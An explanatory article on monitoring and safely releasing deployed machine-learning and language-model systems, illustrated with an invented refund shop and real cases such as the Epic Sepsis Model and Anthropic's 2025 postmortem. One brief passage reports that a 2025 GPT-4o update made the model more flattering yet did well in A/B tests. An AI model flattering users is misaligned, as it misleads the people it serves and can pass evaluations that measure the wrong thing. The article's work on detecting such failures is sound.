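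Large samples cause the opposite problem, because chance differences shrink as the data grow. With a million old and a million new records, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. A big service will find that nearly everything has changed "significantly" since last month, even if no customer could notice. It can avoid this by raising an alarm only when a change exceeds a set size, such as five percentage points in the share of any group, and using the statistical test only to rule out chance.

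The choice of baseline also affects which changes are detected. A shop that compares December with November will get an alarm every Christmas. If it compares each week with the one before, it may miss a share that moves by half a percentage point a week, or 26 points a year. Comparing with both last week and the same week last year would reduce both problems.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

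An ordinary statistical test is designed to check a fixed amount of data once. Monitoring repeats the check as data arrives, which makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated sequences, each of 1,000 yes-or-no values, in which nothing changed. As the data came in, they recalculated an ordinary lower limit for the average, at a setting that should be wrong 10% of the time. The share of sequences in which the limit had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%, but it stayed within 10% for a limit designed for continuous checking.

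One family of such methods works like a bet. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of at most 10%, and staff check randomly chosen claims one at a time. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each check, bets a fifth of his money that the claim is wrong, at odds of nine to one. A wrong claim multiplies his money by 2.8 and a right one multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 10% of claims are wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

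By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying his money by 20, however long he plays and however often anyone checks his balance. The shop can therefore raise an alarm when he reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. A small rise in errors takes far longer to detect than a large one. If the true error rate is 30%, he reaches $20 after about 20 claims. If it is 15%, he needs about 245 claims, even with the best stake of about 6% of his money each time.

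### Detecting only the drift that does harm

A large change in the inputs may do no harm. Suppose the share of customers who send their claims by phone rises from 30% to 60%. The stability index for this feature is 0.38, well above the usual limit for a large change. But if the refund assistant is equally accurate on claims sent by phone and by computer, its error rate stays the same. By contrast, the shift in claim values had an index of only 0.063 but brought 25 more bad claims a day.

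Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore proposed testing the model's errors instead of its inputs. Their method uses labelled data collected before release to calculate an upper limit for the model's original error rate. It uses labelled live cases to calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since release, which remains valid even when checked continuously. It raises an alarm when the live lower limit exceeds the original upper limit by more than a tolerance the user chooses. If the shop's original upper limit is 12% and its tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm goes off when the live lower limit passes 17%.

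They tried this on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and then gave it images distorted in several ways. Motion blur and added zigzag lines visibly changed the images but did not consistently cause harmful errors. Moving the digit within the image did, though to a person this is arguably the mildest distortion. In another experiment they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant harm. People are evidently poor at guessing which changes will harm a model, and a test that detects any change in the inputs would not separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

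An average taken since release reacts slowly to a late change. If the shop's assistant is wrong 10% of the time for 300 days and 30% of the time for the next 30, its average error rate is still below 12%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because with enough tests a false alarm will eventually occur, and the method can only ensure a minimum average time before it does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents another method for finding the moment of change. Its expected delay in detecting a harmful shift is shorter when the shift raises the model's average loss by more.

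All these methods need labels, which may be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many supplied by another model. Suppose the other model labels 12% of the shop's unchecked claims as wrong. On a sample that staff have checked, it labels 14% as wrong, but staff find only 10%. It overstates the error rate by four points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. On average, the correction removes the other model's bias even if that model is poor, but a poor model saves fewer labels.

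In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and by step 280 its average error rate had passed the allowed level. A method that combined the true labels with labels from a model raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. With the strongest labelling model, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450. In an image experiment, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method using only true labels at about step 800, while a method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

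The saving was modest, and all the methods were slow. Even the combined method needed about 220 steps to detect the harm in the language model experiment, and the usual setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A firm that wanted at most 5% would have to wait longer. The researchers also created the shifts themselves, using standard test data. Such evidence is typical of the field, where Naveed and colleagues found that only nine of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool had evaluated it in live production.

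### Harm that no input check can detect

After the shop's fraudsters switch to cheap goods, 200 of its 1,000 daily claims are still for more than $100. The stability index is zero, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects no change, and a classifier cannot distinguish old claims from new ones. More data would not help these checks detect the switch, because the distribution of the inputs has not changed.

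Suppose the fraud model flags every claim over $100. It used to flag 60 of the 100 bad claims each day, and now it flags 10. Its predictions depend only on the inputs, which haven't changed, so it still flags 200 claims a day and a chart of its predictions looks normal. The number of bad claims is also still 100 a day.

The shop can discover the change only by finding out whether individual claims are bad, including some that the model did not flag. If staff investigate 50 random claims a day, about 40 of them will be for $100 or less. Over ten days, staff would find about 45 bad claims among these smaller ones, up from about 20 before the change.

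## Measuring quality when the right answer is late or missing

Drift tests cannot detect the fraudsters' switch to cheap goods. The invented shop needs labels for recent claims to notice it, but some labels arrive weeks late and others never arrive.

### Why labels are late or never arrive

Suppose the shop refunds a kettle on 1 September because the customer says it is broken. The customer has four weeks to send it back, and the warehouse tests it a week after that, so the shop may not learn that the kettle works until early October.

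Late labels distort charts. If the shop has confirmed half of a day's frauds after six weeks and nearly all of them after twelve, a chart of confirmed frauds by date of claim will fall towards the present even while fraud is rising. The shop should compare claims of the same age, for example by counting the frauds it confirmed within six weeks of each claim made in July and in August. Even this comparison will mislead if the warehouse has become slower.

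When the assistant refuses a claim, the customer keeps the kettle and nobody tests it, so the shop never learns whether the refusal was right. Some customers appeal, but they are not a random sample, since an honest customer may decide that $15 is not worth the effort while a determined fraudster persists. A shop that judges its assistant only by the claims it paid could refuse hundreds of honest customers without noticing. Three of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held had a similar problem. For instance, the owners of a system that recommends content do not learn how users would have reacted to the items it did not show.

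### Ways to get labels

The simplest remedy is to wait for the right answers. This costs nothing up front, but if a fault makes the system wrongly pay 20 claims a day at $60 each, twelve weeks of waiting will cost about $100,000.

The shop can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier event that usually goes with the outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital can check how well the algorithm predicts five-day survival and treat any change as an early warning. The shop could count complaints within three days of a decision, but this would miss most payments made in error, because the customers who receive them rarely complain.

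Staff can also review a random sample of claims on the day they arrive. They can tell whether the assistant followed the policy given the facts in the trace, but usually not whether the customer lied about the kettle, so their labels measure less than the warehouse's test does.

To estimate how often it wrongly refuses claims, the shop can pay a small random share of the claims it would otherwise refuse and test the goods when they come back. If it refuses 100 claims a day and pays 2% of them, it pays 200 extra claims over 100 days, for a total of $12,000. Suppose 20 of those 200 customers are honest. Then about 10% of refusals are wrong, with a margin of about four percentage points. The shop owed those 20 customers their money anyway, so the information cost at most $10,800. The shop might exclude claims above $500 to limit its losses, but it would then learn nothing about its refusals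 of those claims.

The last remedy is to use a model, usually a language model, as a judge that reads each case and marks it as good or bad. It can read all 1,000 claims on the day they arrive. Like the staff, it has only the trace to work from, and it makes mistakes of its own.

### Correcting the count of an imperfect judge

Suppose the shop's judge compares each reply with the policy and flags replies that misstate it. Its sensitivity, the share of bad replies it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of good replies it does not flag, is 97%. It flags 6% of all replies, or 60 a day.

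Those 60 consist of bad replies that it caught and good replies that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's numbers, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%, so about 39 of the day's 1,000 replies are bad. The judge flags 31 of them and misses 8. It also flags 29 of the 961 good replies, so about half of its flags are right.

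*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction can raise the count as well as lower it, because an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the shop's judge, the switch happens at 13%. If 30% of replies were bad, it would flag only 26%.

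### Estimating the judge's two error rates

The shop can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having staff label some replies that the judge has also assessed. If the judge flags 80 of the 100 replies that staff call bad, its sensitivity is about 80%. If it flags 3 of the 100 that staff call good, its specificity is about 97%.

At a rate of 3.9%, staff would have to read about 2,600 random replies to find 100 bad ones. They also have to read replies that the judge passed, because if they took bad replies only from those it flagged, the judge would have caught every one in the sample and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

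Suppose the judge flags 1,800 of a month's 30,000 replies. Staff read 200 of the flagged replies and find 104 bad, then read 600 of the other 28,200 and find 5 bad. Scaling up gives about 936 bad replies among the flagged and 235 among the rest, so the judge's sensitivity is 936 / 1,171, or 80%. But the 235 is extrapolated from only five bad replies, and by chance staff could easily have found two or eleven instead. The plausible range for sensitivity is therefore about 63% to 92%.

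Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate that covers sampling error in both the judge's marks and the labelled sample. If staff have labelled 100 bad and 100 good replies, the 95% range around the shop's 3.9% is roughly zero to 8%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. Nearly all replies are good, so a small error in the estimated share of them wrongly flagged greatly changes the estimated number of false flags. With 1,000 good replies labelled instead of 100, the range narrows to about 2.5% to 5.3%.

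The shop could also skip the judge and have staff label 1,100 random replies. That would give a range of about 2.8% to 5.0%, slightly narrower than the range from using the judge with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge works better than human labels alone. The judge has to be accurate, and it helps most when the true rate is near 50%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, human labels alone worked better than using any of the seven judges they tested, though the strongest judges came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

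The shop's judge is more useful for finding individual bad replies. Staff can read the 60 replies it flags in five hours and correct 31 of them that day, whereas they would find only two or three bad ones by reading random replies for the same time. The judge can also track the rate of bad replies from day to day without new labels, but only while its error rates stay the same.

### What happens when the judge's error rates change

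Suppose the supplier updates the judge's model and its specificity falls from 97% to 95%. The true rate is still 3.9%, but the judge now flags 7.9% of replies. The shop, still using the old figures, calculates a true rate of 6.4% and starts looking for a fault in the assistant. If instead the assistant begins to make subtler mistakes and the judge's sensitivity falls to 50%, the flagged rate drops to 4.8% and the formula gives 2.4%, so the assistant seems to have improved.

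Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the live data, provided the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are the same in both. Some other methods become biased in that case, including the one that subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers hold for another's. Two judges marked answers to exam questions from two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler added sensitivity and specificity and subtracted one, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is guessing. The result is also the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs.

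| Subject | Judge | Score on Gemma 3's answers | Score on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

When judging Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large did barely better than guessing. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models in the harder of the two subjects, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. In one of his simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than one based on the judge's raw marks. A shop that changes its assistant's model should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates on the new model's replies before comparing the two models.

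Researchers sometimes have to assume that a model's error rates on labelled data also hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On a labelled set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these figures to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the paper describes the assumption that the same error rates apply to those pairs as "plausible but untested".

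### A judge that noticed faults and a gate that ignored them

An accurate judge does not help if the rest of the system does not use its scores. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They work for the firm that runs the system. A program generated the test conversations, a language model judged them, and a separate check, the gate, decided whether each conversation passed. People then read the transcripts.

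In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic checks had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. The judge's notes did mention many such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes on 125 that it suspected of having a fault, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the order-confirmation step. But its scoring form had headings only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

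Even a heading for cart errors would not have stopped a bad conversation, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero out of 23 therefore reflects how the firm had connected the parts and is poor evidence of how well language models can judge. The paper also does not establish how many of the 125 notes were right.

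Judges may have trouble detecting faults that depend on earlier parts of a conversation. In one of the study's tests, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Evaluating the agent's answer requires knowing what was in the cart, so a judge that scores only the tone of the last reply will miss the danger.

The correction formula could not have fixed the gate's count. If a check flags nothing and never flags a good case, the formula gives a true rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero. If its sensitivity is also zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The shop can't tell from the number of flags whether there were no bad claims that day or the judge was disconnected, so somebody has to read some of the claims that passed.

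### The Epic Sepsis Model and the timing of the label

Hospitals have run into these problems on a large scale. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which calculates a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

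Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known test of the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They analysed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, between December 2018 and October 2019. Using official surveillance criteria, or billing codes combined with clinical signs, they identified sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

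The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its alerts were right. In 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's labels, which identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, objected that a model trained on such labels learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team excluded scores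 made after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the result, saying the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that a hospital should do first. Epic said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

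A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Finding the 183 patients is a benefit if the alerts would have led to earlier treatment, but staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each one.

Later work confirmed that timing mattered. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that evaluated the model at three points during the hospital stays of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. The model could apparently pick up signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test.

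In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, scoring it once per stay and again on its hour-by-hour predictions.

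| Patients and method | Version | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, whole stay | 1 | 0.87 | – |
| Michigan, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 1 | 0.62 | – |
| Michigan, before anyone ordered a blood culture | 1 | 0.53 | – |
| Four health systems, once per visit | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, once per visit | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tufts, once per stay | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
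| Tufts, hour by hour | 2 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Tufts, hour by hour, with repeat alerts muted for eight hours | 2 | 0.53 | – |

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. It kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But at least 74% of its alerts were false at a threshold that caught 60% of cases. That threshold varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

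The Tufts results depend heavily on what counts as one case. Scoring each stay once measures whether the model ever warned about a patient. But a nurse has to respond to each alert, and on the hourly measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues used an untuned model and averaged the results differently, so the two studies do not show which figure another hospital should expect. That hospital would have to measure its own. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

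### How alerts change the labels

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the labels later used to judge it. In the simplest feedback loop, the model raises an alert, somebody acts on it, and the action prevents the predicted outcome. The records then show an alert with no bad outcome, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose the shop's fraud model flags 50 claims a day, 30 of them fraudulent, and misses another 20 frauds. Its precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) and its sensitivity (the share of frauds it flags) are both 60%. Staff then start asking every flagged customer for a photo of the damage, and 24 of the 30 fraudsters drop their claims. Because no goods come back from those 24, the shop doesn't record them as frauds. That leaves 6 recorded frauds among the 50 flagged claims and 26 in all, so measured precision falls to 12% and measured sensitivity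 to 23%, even though the model is as accurate as before and the shop is losing less money.

If the shop then retrained the model on these records, the 24 dropped claims would enter the training set as honest ones, and the model would learn not to flag similar claims. Staff would stop asking for photos for those claims, and the frauds would return.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this loop for models that predict harm to patients. The simulation kept the model's true accuracy constant and varied how often an alert led to treatment. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed precision by about 65%. With that error, a true precision of 50% would be measured as 17.5%. A hospital might then replace a model that seemed inaccurate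 only because its alerts led to treatment that prevented harm.

Their correction estimates how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adds them back. In the shop, the model prevented 24 frauds among 50 flagged claims, or 48%. Adding this to the observed 12% gives the true precision of 60%. The number of prevented outcomes is hard to determine, however. A hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records, and the estimate will be wrong if doctors tended to treat patients who were sicker in ways the records don't capture. The correction worked well in the simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet extended it to models that make repeated predictions for one patient, as the sepsis model does.

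The loop can also make a model look better than it is. The four-system study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a patient may meet the definition of sepsis partly because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version was introduced, but the first version had already been raising alerts at all four systems, so alerts may have raised the earlier rates too. At Tufts the second version ran silently, so its scores could not influence the labels.

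A direct way to break the loop is to withhold the model's alerts for a few randomly chosen cases and see what happens. Ansari and colleagues warn that this could endanger patients once doctors rely on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently for the same reason.

The shop risks only money. Each day, staff could pay 5 of the 50 flagged claims, chosen at random, without asking for a photo. After 20 days they would have 100 such claims, about 60 of them fraudulent, enough to estimate the model's precision to within about ten percentage points. About 48 of those fraudsters would have dropped their claims if staff had asked for a photo, so the test would cost about $2,880. The shop could also use the 100 claims for retraining, counting each one ten times to represent the flagged claims whose labels the photo requests had altered.

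## Testing changes in stages and on the live service

The invented shop measured its fraud model by handling a few randomly chosen claims differently from the rest. It can test a new version of the refund assistant similarly, by trying it on a few claims before letting it decide all 1,000 a day. The new version might have another language model, a reworded prompt or only a different threshold. Even small changes need testing. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, attributes most of the company's incidents to new programs or new settings.

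| Stage | Who gets the new version's decisions | A fault it could reveal in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | The new model refuses claims for damaged goods that the old one pays |
| Canary release | About 5% of customers | The payment tool rejects the new model's way of writing amounts |
| Randomised comparison | Half of the customers | Complaints rise from 2% of claims to 2.5% |
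| Full release | Everyone | The servers run out of memory at the noon peak |
| Repeated live tests | Nobody, since the shop sends test claims | The supplier changes the language model overnight |

### Running a new version unseen

In shadow running, the shop sends each claim to both versions, acts only on the old version's decision, and logs the new one's. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes how the ride-hailing firm runs new models this way for days or weeks, and can pause them when its servers are busy. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that by 2025, more than 75% of the firm's critical online uses of models included a shadow test.

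Both versions decide the same claims, so staff need to read only those on which the versions disagree. Suppose there are 60 of these among a day's 1,000 claims. The versions are right or wrong together on the other 940, which therefore don't affect the comparison. If the old version was right on 40 of the 60 and the new one on 20, the new version made 20 more errors that day. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce such an uneven split only once or twice in a hundred tries. Some disagreements may come from the randomness of the language model, so the shop should also run the old version twice and count how often its decisions differ.

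*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow running with isolated tests in a case study of embodied agents, which control a physical or simulated body. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected regressions, and shadow running found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying because it appeared only under live timing. These proportions depend on the faults in those experiments and could be quite different for a refund assistant.

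The shadow version must not be able to pay anyone. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system could lead to charges for real customers, and a copied claim could similarly cause a second refund. The shop has to connect the shadow version to a dummy payment tool, which leaves the real connection untested. The shop also learns nothing about how customers react to the new replies, because customers see only the old version's replies and ask their follow-up questions about those.

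### Releasing to a few customers first

In a canary release, engineers give a change to a small share of customers for a limited time and compare those customers' results with everyone else's. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them, so the error rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point. Engineers could mistake that rise for ordinary variation, but if they chart the two versions separately, they see the 20% error rate immediately.

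Google's guide advises against comparing the service before and after a change, because a Monday differs from a Sunday even when nothing has been changed. The canary should also run during busy hours, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. Engineers also need to check the period each measure covers. If they judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, it may fail because of errors that occurred before it began.

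Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. By that estimate, preventing the rest would require other safeguards.

Canary releases are harder to interpret when the data are drifting. Suppose the shop retrains its fraud model while customers are returning phones with bad batteries. The new model may do better than the old one in the canary, then do worse once the returns stop. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that drift can also corrupt the new model, and that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases under drift.

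### How many cases a comparison needs

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for comparing two groups of equal size. For a yes-or-no measure it is approximately

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of cases in each group, d is the difference to detect, and p is the average of the two groups' rates.

The 16 comes from the choice of significance threshold and the chosen chance of detecting a real difference. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Engineers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the real difference, d, has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d²,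 or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

Suppose the old refund assistant decides 10% of claims wrongly, and the shop labels equal numbers of claims from each version.

| Error rate of the new version | Claims needed per group | Days if the new version gets 5% of claims | Days if it gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| 15% | 700 | 14 | 2 |
| 12% | 3,900 | 78 | 8 |

A canary in a small shop can detect a severe failure but not a modest decline in quality. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests a canary on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old prompt if quality or user satisfaction drops. The shop's canary would receive between 50 and 200 claims in that time. Even with 200, it could reliably detect only a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20%. In a service with a million requests a day, the canary would receive at least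 50,000.

The last row of the table also shows how much staff time shadow running can save. Staff would need 650 hours to read 7,800 claims at five minutes each, but they read the 60 disagreements in five hours.

Large firms also need big samples to rule out small losses. Uber calculated that it needed a total of about 18,000 users in the two groups to be 90% confident that a measure averaging about 0.8 had not fallen by more than 3%.

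The formula assumes that cases are independent, but claims from the same customer usually are not. A customer who writes unclear messages will tend to get several bad decisions. Zhou and colleagues at Apple allowed for such links and found that one test on 10% of daily traffic needed four weeks instead of the one week that the ordinary formula gave.

### Randomised comparison

After a successful canary, the shop can assign half of its customers at random to the new version, mainly to measure small effects on customers that staff cannot judge from the claims alone. To detect a rise in complaints from 2% to 2.5%, the shop needs about 14,000 claims in each group, which take 28 days to collect.

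A live test should assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning each claim separately. Google gives the example of a client whose first request goes to the new version and whose second goes to the old. The first response may change what the client sends next, so the new version affects the old one's results. Keeping each customer on one version prevents this within a conversation, but the shop then has to allow for several claims from the same person.

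A worse system can still do better in a randomised comparison if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2025, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering did well in A/B tests. The shop therefore has to compare its guardrail measures too.

### Full release and the way back

Some faults appear only when everybody uses the new version. A model that needs more memory may handle 5% of claims and then fail at the noon peak, so the shop needs a quick way to return to the old version (a rollback). One method is to keep two complete copies of the system and switch customers between them. This makes rollback very fast but needs twice the equipment.

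Uber starts each release with a small share of traffic and automatically restores the last good version if errors, delays or processor use pass set limits. Those limits would not catch a silent failure, such as a model that politely refuses valid claims. The shop would also need a measure of quality, such as the share of replies that its corrected judge rates as bad.

Restoring the old model may not be enough to undo a release. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the model as one unit with everything it depends on, including search indexes and the steps that prepare its inputs. Suppose the shop's new version came with a renumbered policy text. If engineers restore only the old model and prompt, the assistant may look up section 4 for the rule on damaged goods and find the rule on gift cards instead.

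A rollback also cannot recover money already paid out. If the new version wrongly pays 50 more claims a day at $60 each, it will have paid out an extra $6,000 by the time it is rolled back two days later.

### Repeated tests against the live service

The shop controls its own releases but not those of the firm that supplies its language model. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that suppliers update hosted models without changing the version name. They propose that customers write down how the model is allowed to behave, group their tests by risk, and block any update that fails. They acknowledge that setting reliable pass marks is still an open problem when a model's answers vary from run to run. A customer cannot block an update that the supplier has already made, though it can switch to another model or supplier.

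Researchers have found cheap ways to detect changes in a hosted model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the network addresses through which programs reach a model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or fragment of a word), along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they looked for jumps well beyond an endpoint's normal variation.

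Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. None of the four providers the researchers contacted confirmed a particular change, though one said it made changes regularly. Checking an endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question algebra test. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities needed for the check.

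A second method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change in the model can then noticeably change how often each reply appears. They found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tested.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead compare the replies to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 short requests each time. When they deliberately changed the model, its software or its numerical precision, the next comparison detected the change. Detecting a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 comparisons. They also monitored the model Kimi K2 at several providers. Nearly every comparison at one provider signalled a change,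 while none did at the model's own maker. A third provider, Parasail, confirmed that one of the signals coincided with a move to other hardware after a machine failed.

Like the drift tests, these methods detect a change without showing whether it does any harm. The shop can use them as an hourly alarm. It can also send 100 old claims with known answers through the live assistant every night, with payments switched off. If the assistant decides a claim correctly on 20 nights and then gets it wrong on three nights in a row, an engineer should look at it.

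### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already testing changes in several ways and releasing them in stages when three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains what went wrong. Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, using Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

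| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A wrong setting starts to corrupt some output from TPU servers |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler fault (the postmortem gives both dates) |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
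| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Engineers undo the setting that corrupted output |
| 4 September | They correct the routing and undo the new token code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | They undo the token code for Opus 3 |

The first fault was in routing, the step that assigns each request to a server. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of one million tokens, the most text the model could take in at once. Some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. The postmortem does not explain why these servers did worse on short requests.

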